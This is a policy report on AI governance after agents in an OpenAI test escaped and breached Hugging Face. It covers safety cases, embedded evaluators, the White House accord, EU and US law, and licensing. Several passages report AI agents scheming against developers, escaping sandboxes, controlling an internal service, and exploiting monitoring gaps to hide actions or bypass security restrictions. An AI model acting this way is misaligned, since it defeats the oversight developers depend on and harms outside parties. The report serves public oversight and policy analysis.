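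OpenAI's statement in September partly meets the objection, because it moves the argument to before training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to a separate "pretraining safety case", since decisions at different stages affect one another. For example, persistence is useful in a coding assistant but dangerous in a hacking test with a weak sandbox. Two separate documents could each look reasonable without addressing this.

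Other critics doubt that developers should write safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks the format makes people reason worse and that companies should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case suggests both sides have a point, because the people who wrote it used the right format but assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

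Somebody also has to accept the remaining risk. In one set of experiments, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reduced the rate of scheming (secretly working against the developer's intentions) from over 10% to under 1%. If a rate of 1% carried over to the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages in July, about 12 of them would still scheme. In a safety-critical industry, a named "risk owner" decides whether to tolerate such a risk or spend more to reduce it. At an AI company, the risk owner is the developer, although Hugging Face suffered much of the damage in July.

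At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can advise against releasing a model, the chief executive can refuse to release it, and the board can overrule him. The company's policy gives no outsider a comparable right to reject the safety case, so an outside expert who finds a flaw in it can only try to persuade the company. Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, could keep Hunterston's reactor shut until it accepted a new safety case.

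### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could at least examine the evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release, as outside evaluators usually did until recently, couldn't have caught the problems behind the July breach. A model may do damage inside the company long before release, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it would benefit if companies accepted its argument.

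Amodei promised such access in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI had already piloted a smaller arrangement with METR and Redwood Research. The table draws on CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* for that pilot and on UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* for METR's work at Anthropic.

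| | Pilot at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | METR at Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One from each organisation, accompanied on site | Six |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors |
| Publication | A broad summary, while OpenAI received the full 61-page report | METR's own assessments, which Anthropic can't block |
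| Redactions | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed | Anthropic can request them only in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether they were justified |

Even the limited pilot was useful. In three weeks, two visitors found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the visitors haven't verified this.

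On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations, especially as nobody forced OpenAI to give them access. But he argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, and that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different, weaker commitment.

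Evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic says they shouldn't own shares in or depend on the company they evaluate. Yet its first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties. Accenture may still do the work well, but publishing a damaging report would risk its joint business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract. The independence of METR, a nonprofit, is easier to trust.

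Anthropic compares METR's team to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) manages with as few as two resident inspectors at a nuclear site, but a reactor changes far more slowly than an AI company's models.

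Bank inspectors differ from METR more in authority than in number. A bank can't dismiss its inspectors, and their regulator can order the bank to change. METR works at Anthropic by agreement and can publish its findings, but it can't stop a training run. Its position is closer to that of America's air accident investigators, who publish findings but can't order changes.

### The White House accord

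On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that commits the companies to four layers of control. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. Under the accord, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it, and an independent board committee oversees the results.

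Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it isn't legally binding, contains no penalties, and gives no federal agency the job of supervising it. The accord also doesn't specify who may audit a company or what the auditor must test, so a company could hire a friendly auditor to check something easy and still claim to comply. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from stricter requirements.

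Little of the accord had come due by early December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials and the companies agreed on these dates:

- by 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces how it will introduce its internal controls
- by 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

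The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but the White House hasn't set a penalty for missing them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by around the beginning of February, 120 days after its announcement on 4 October. The law firm sees the accord as a move towards lighter regulation and quotes Trump's description of it as "self-policing".

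The companies have in some respects gone further than the accord required. Anthropic, for example, gave up its right to block METR's reports. The accord's main contribution may be to bring in companies that hadn't volunteered as much, but nobody can judge that until the first deadlines pass.

### Knowledge, speed and control

OpenAI had better access to the facts about its systems than anyone else, but it needed outsiders to help it use them. It built the package service, holds the agents' transcripts and understands how it trained them, while a regulator would have to ask for all of this. Supporters of self-enforcement can therefore argue that a developer knows its systems best. But before the breach, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered, and two visitors later found gaps in the company's monitoring that its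 own staff had missed or hadn't fixed.

A stronger argument is that companies can act quickly. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent within minutes, and the company stopped the affected run and then paused its other frontier training. No court or agency could have reacted as quickly. The response in July was slow, though an outside regulator would probably have been slower still. That delay shows that a company's ability to act quickly helps only if someone there decides to act.

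Only the developer can switch off its own servers, so it has to respond first in an emergency, but that doesn't mean it should have final authority. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't operate any reactors, but it can order an operator to shut one down. An AI regulator could similarly leave emergency shutdowns to the company and decide for itself whether the system may restart.

Self-enforcement looks weakest at the restart. In both August and October, OpenAI decided which safeguards were necessary, judged that it had them, and resumed training. It may have been right each time. METR and Redwood could examine parts of its systems, but neither had the power to keep training stopped until the company showed that it was ready.

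Competition has so far had a mixed effect. It led Anthropic to drop its pledge, but OpenAI accepted delays and large computing bills, and gave up a planned release, while racing its competitors. This is evidence that a company will sometimes restrain itself without being forced to. However, OpenAI had commercial reasons to be careful after a recent and very public failure, and its September pause lasted only 11 days. It has not faced a harder test, such as pausing for six months while a competitor released a better model.

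## The EU AI Act and US laws

In Europe, developers no longer decide alone whether their safeguards are good enough. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents from AI developers, examine their models, restrict sales and impose fines. No American authority has a comparable set of powers over AI models, though several can demand information or sue, and some states require developers to report serious incidents.

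### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for developers concern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations. Above 10<sup>25</sup>, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a danger of harm on a large scale. (The Commission is reviewing this threshold, since computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.)

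Article 55 requires the provider of such a model, normally its developer, to:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using it
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The code sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a company has five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

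### What the Commission can do

As the law firm Orrick (2024) explains, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other cases under the Act. The Commission's mildest power is to request documents. *Article 91* in the European Commission's official text requires each request to state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers.

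If the documents aren't enough, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model and its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined, which gives the Commission a power that METR's team at Anthropic lacks.

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. It may also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the provider offers suitable commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding. If it did so with OpenAI's promise to keep frontier training offline, for example, OpenAI could no longer drop the promise by publishing a new policy.

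The Act calls all of these measures "requests", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must first hear the provider's side, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

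So the Commission cannot shut down an AI system itself. It can fine companies that disobey, which works well against those that want to keep selling in Europe, but its procedure is better suited to a dispute that lasts for months than to an agent that is already breaking into computers.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. His firm represents such providers, so he saw the process from their side. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which inspectors can learn of documents they wouldn't otherwise know to request.

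Reports disagree about when the Commission first asked about the summer's incidents. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with the incidents, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also dates the Commission's approach to October. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, 6 November.

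Most likely, there were two rounds of requests. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the first requests went to the most advanced providers around the world. These requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, which would relate to the incidents but not only to them. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, which ones affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

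A reporting duty can't reveal what companies don't know. Virkkunen conceded that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said the companies had filed reports, but these didn't give an overall picture, partly because the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the Commission's questions by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. By then, it had not announced a formal investigation or a fine against either company.

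The New Indian Express article *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the AI Office has about 125 staff and that the Commission has sent more than 30 requests on subjects from copyright to safety. It also reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls. A legal right to examine a model is of limited use while another government can block access to it.

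### Does the Act cover testing?

The Commission's investigation could fail because the AI Act may not cover the July escapes. Article 2(8), as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is on the market or in service. The escapes happened during tests, and OpenAI never released the main model involved.

The legislators wrote the exemption to protect scientific freedom, according to the Act's preamble (published by artificialintelligenceact.eu). That is sensible, since a university shouldn't need to satisfy product rules before it has a product. But the legislators seem to have assumed that a model can't do much harm to the public before its release. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping from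 tests and that it was a stretch to say an escaped agent had been put into service.

A Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good reason to have such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, think the Act has no such rule.

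The Commission has better arguments in the text itself, though none of them settles the matter.

Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. This wording suggests that some activity before release counts. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, in which the incidents are evidence of poor risk assessment during internal research. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. On that reading, the duty covers how a company developed a model that it later sold, but not a model that stays in the laboratory.

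Some of the agents may also have run on a model that OpenAI was already selling. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved. If a model is on the European market, Article 55 still applies to its provider during further testing. The Commission would then have to show how much of the damage came from that model rather than the unreleased one.

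The EU AI Act may also apply to a model used only inside the company that developed it, because that use may count as putting the model into service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for some purely internal uses, but it doesn't cover systemic-risk models. Apollo Research also thinks the Act arguably applies once a system is in use internally. This reading would cover an agent that writes a company's code, but a hacking test is much harder to count as use.

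The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Agents that attack a real company are acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as something a developer does on purpose to gather data about a system's intended use. OpenAI was trying to keep its agents out of real-world conditions.

The lawyers' reading fits the Act's wording better if only the unreleased model is considered. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The Commission has a stronger case if it treats the breach as evidence about how OpenAI manages the models it sells. OpenAI filed an incident report about the German wiki that its agents hijacked, but The Next Web notes that nobody has explained which duty the company was fulfilling. A company may report an incident to stay on good terms with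 a regulator, and a court could still decide that the law didn't require the report.

### American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

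They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the report is due within 24 hours and goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger. The law also prohibits retaliation against employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This gives some legal force to the policies described in the previous section. The company can still rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore avoid a penalty for breaking a promise to pause by withdrawing the promise first.

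New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of overseeing them. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but the three states define that term differently.

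Two other California measures deal with the people who check developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers' safety, and that certified developers get some protection against injury lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but also a reason to prefer the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, but wouldn't by itself require any company to undergo an audit. The register would help with a weakness of the White House accord, which lets companies choose almost anyone as their auditor.

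These penalties are small for the companies. A $1 million penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The publicity of a lawsuit and the documents disclosed in court probably matter more.

### American investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny reports that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are demands for documents that a court can enforce. The FTC's general powers cover unfair and deceptive business practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek a court order, or penalties if the company has broken an earlier order.

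The FTC Act covers some safety failures more clearly than others. If a company told customers that its agents ran in a secure sandbox and knew this was false, the FTC could call that deception. The case would be harder if the company had made no such claim and the victim was another business.

State attorneys general have moved faster. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it in November. According to ITWeb, he holds developers responsible for preventing cyberattacks "during model testing and development" as well as after release, so he doesn't accept the distinction between the two stages that is at the centre of the European dispute. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has also sent a subpoena and that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents. A legal nonprofit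 has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. The company calls that case completely without merit.

These authorities rely mostly on old fraud, consumer protection and hacking laws. The laws have the advantage of not exempting AI research, but they mainly apply after somebody has been harmed.

| Authority | Power to look | Power to stop | Before or after release | Highest penalty | Used by early December 2026 |
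|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, models and source code | Can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | After release; disputed before | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | More than 30 information requests to AI companies |
| California's attorney general | Subpoenas; the state also receives reports under SB 53 | Can ask a court | Both | $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI |
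| New York | Incident reports under the RAISE Act | Can ask a court | Both | $1 million, then $3 million | Act not yet in force |
| Federal Trade Commission | Civil investigative demands | Can ask a court, or agree on binding terms with the company | Both, if the practice is unfair or deceptive | Usually none for a first offence | Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic |

Only the Commission has an explicit power to examine a model, and nobody in the table can stop one immediately. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which has not become law. It would require some developers to keep the technical means to slow or shut down their systems, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026).

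### The July intrusion under each law

If all these laws had been fully in force in July 2026 and none had an exemption for testing, the relevant dates would be 27 June, when OpenAI's staff received an alert about the agents; 11 July, when the agents broke into Hugging Face; and 20 July, when OpenAI connected the agents to the breach.

If OpenAI's duty to report began on 20 July, the deadlines would have been:

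- New York: 23 July
- the EU's code of practice: 25 July
- California: 4 August.

By then OpenAI had already stopped the agents and told the public. Officials confirmed in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that it had also told the Commission before its announcement on 21 July. The legal deadlines would not have required it to notify the authorities any sooner.

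The two American reports might not have been required. The Institute for Law & AI calls it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered a duty to report under any of the three state laws. California's definition of a reportable incident, for example, includes loss of control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Lawyers could disagree about whether a hacking test counts as one designed to bring out deception.

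If the five-day reporting period started instead at the first serious warning, the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 2 July, nine days before the break-in. But the responders on duty didn't think the run needed stopping, so they probably wouldn't have thought to notify EU regulators. A law would have to explicitly make agents' control of an internal service reportable, even when no outsider has been harmed.

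With such a report, the Commission could have asked OpenAI questions immediately. Before demanding measures against a systemic risk, it would have had to consult a board of member states and then evaluate the model, which is unlikely to take less than nine days. It could have asked OpenAI to take a model off the market, but the main model wasn't on the market. California's emergency office could have read the report and passed it on, and the attorney general could have asked a judge for an urgent order. Under the proposed Kill Switch Act, federal officials might have been able to order the run stopped if they knew about it and understood what they were reading.

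An early report could have helped even without an order. An official might have phoned to ask why agents with control of a package service were still running, and OpenAI's leaders would have had to find out. But a duty to report every near miss would produce many reports, and the AI Office would need staff to read them. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's Darden School also warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from volunteering information. A reporting duty without penalties for the near miss itself would reduce that risk.

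### Who can stop a deployed system

A business's AI agent usually depends on several organisations. Suppose an online shop's agent, which answers emails and issues refunds, starts sending customers' addresses to strangers. A developer owns the model, which runs on a cloud company's computers.

A customer who notices a problem can complain and stop writing to the agent, but has no control over it. The shop can cut off the agent's access to email and the customer database within minutes. The developer can suspend the shop's account or change the model for everyone. The cloud company can switch off the machines, though this might also stop thousands of agents belonging to its other customers.

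The effect of a legal order depends on whether it is directed at the shop or the developer. A European data protection authority can order the shop to stop processing personal data, which ends this leak but doesn't help another shop with the same problem. The Commission's powers under Article 93 apply to providers, so it would approach the developer, and withdrawing the model would affect every European customer at once. Withdrawal is appropriate if the fault is in the model, but if the shop carelessly set the permissions of a sound model, it would harm all the other customers, perhaps including a hospital that depends on the model.

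A business that modifies a model can become its provider, but only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines suggest, as a rule of thumb, that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, an amount few businesses would come close to using.

Article 93 doesn't address the cloud company, but a court or the police can use other laws to order it to act. It may be the only organisation still able to act if the developer has gone bankrupt or refuses to answer. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses, but it often can't tell what the customer's agents are doing, and customers have good reasons to keep that private.

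If a developer and its computers are in America, European officials can't physically disconnect the computers. They can threaten to fine the developer or bar it from the European market, but a developer that doesn't sell in Europe has little to lose from either, even though its agents can still attack European computers.

In an emergency, whoever controls an agent's credentials and machines has the practical power to stop it. The law mainly serves to ensure beforehand that these people have a working off switch, watch for trouble and know they will face consequences if they hesitate. It can also settle who pays afterwards, but the EU has shelved its plan for AI liability rules. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told the news agency AFP that once a company has sold its tools, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible if a model hacks a website.

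### Why nobody can recall published weights

None of this works if the agent runs on the user's own computer. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them, a suitable program and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and they can't cut off people who run those copies by suspending an account.

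A recall works for cars because each car is one object with a registered owner, but a model's weights are a file that people can copy exactly. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. A court can order Hugging Face to remove the file from its website, but this doesn't delete the copies people already have, and anyone who has one can upload it again.

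Even near-perfect obedience wouldn't be enough. Suppose 1,000 people had downloaded a model and each independently had a 99% chance of deleting it when told to. The chance that every copy disappeared would be

0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. The people most likely to keep a dangerous model are also those who most want to use it.

The safeguards are just as hard to keep in place. A company that runs its own model can filter requests and watch for misuse, but a user who has the weights can leave out the filters and train the model further until it no longer refuses. If researchers find a flaw after release, the developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

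Some control remains over published weights because the largest models need expensive processors, which many users rent from cloud companies that can refuse service or obey a court order. This control weakens as hardware gets cheaper and people find ways to shrink models. Businesses that want to stay within the law will also mostly stop using a withdrawn model. For private copies of published weights, the Commission's recall power is a stated constraint that is enforced only where the Commission can find and reach the people running them.

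Publishing a model has benefits, some of which come from the same lack of control. Researchers can examine the model without its developer's permission. A hospital can use it without sending patients' records to another company, and no supplier can withdraw it. These are strong arguments for publishing models of modest ability, but they are weaker for a model that can break into well-protected systems without help, because publication can't be reversed.

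### Licensing before release

A licensing system would require developers to get an authority's approval before releasing certain models, as already happens with aircraft and reactors. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires such approval. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 doesn't mention unreleased models. Even if the Commission can evaluate them, that power alone doesn't oblige developers to wait for its approval.

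The case for requiring a licence before release is simplest for models with published weights, because an order issued after release comes too late. A licence also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as it does on a reactor's operator, whereas the Commission now has to find grounds for acting against a model that is already earning money. And a company that wants to be careful wouldn't have to fear losing customers to a less careful one in the same jurisdiction, since both would have to wait for a licence.

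The most serious objection is that nobody knows what the authority should check. An aviation regulator can compare an aircraft with decades of experience of similar ones, but an AI regulator would have to rely mainly on tests, which are much weaker evidence. If the authority approved only what it could verify, it would reject nearly everything. Approving any model with acceptable test results would give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies.

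Licensing could also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford the lawyers and withstand the delay. A threshold based on computing power spares small developers, but it becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. The authority would need many more technical staff than the AI Office has, and might rely on the developers' own employees, as the FAA did with Boeing. Foreign developers could publish weights without a licence, and if only law-abiding people follow the rules, defenders might have weaker models than attackers.

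Requiring a licence to release a model also wouldn't have prevented the July intrusion, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. To cover that case, a government would have to license dangerous tests or the computing sites where they happen. This may be more practical than licensing releases, because an inspector can check whether a test network has a route to the internet, who receives its alerts and whether they have the authority to stop a run, but can't show that a model is harmless. Researchers would object that this puts officials inside the laboratory, which the AI Act's exemption was meant to avoid.

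A reasonable compromise would make the requirement for advance approval depend on whether a mistake can be undone. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it, so inspections, incident reports and heavy fines may be enough for most uses. Advance approval is much easier to justify for publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, or for testing such a model on a network with any outside connection. The hard part would be deciding which abilities count as dangerous, since the companies that know most about this also have the most to gain from a lenient definition.
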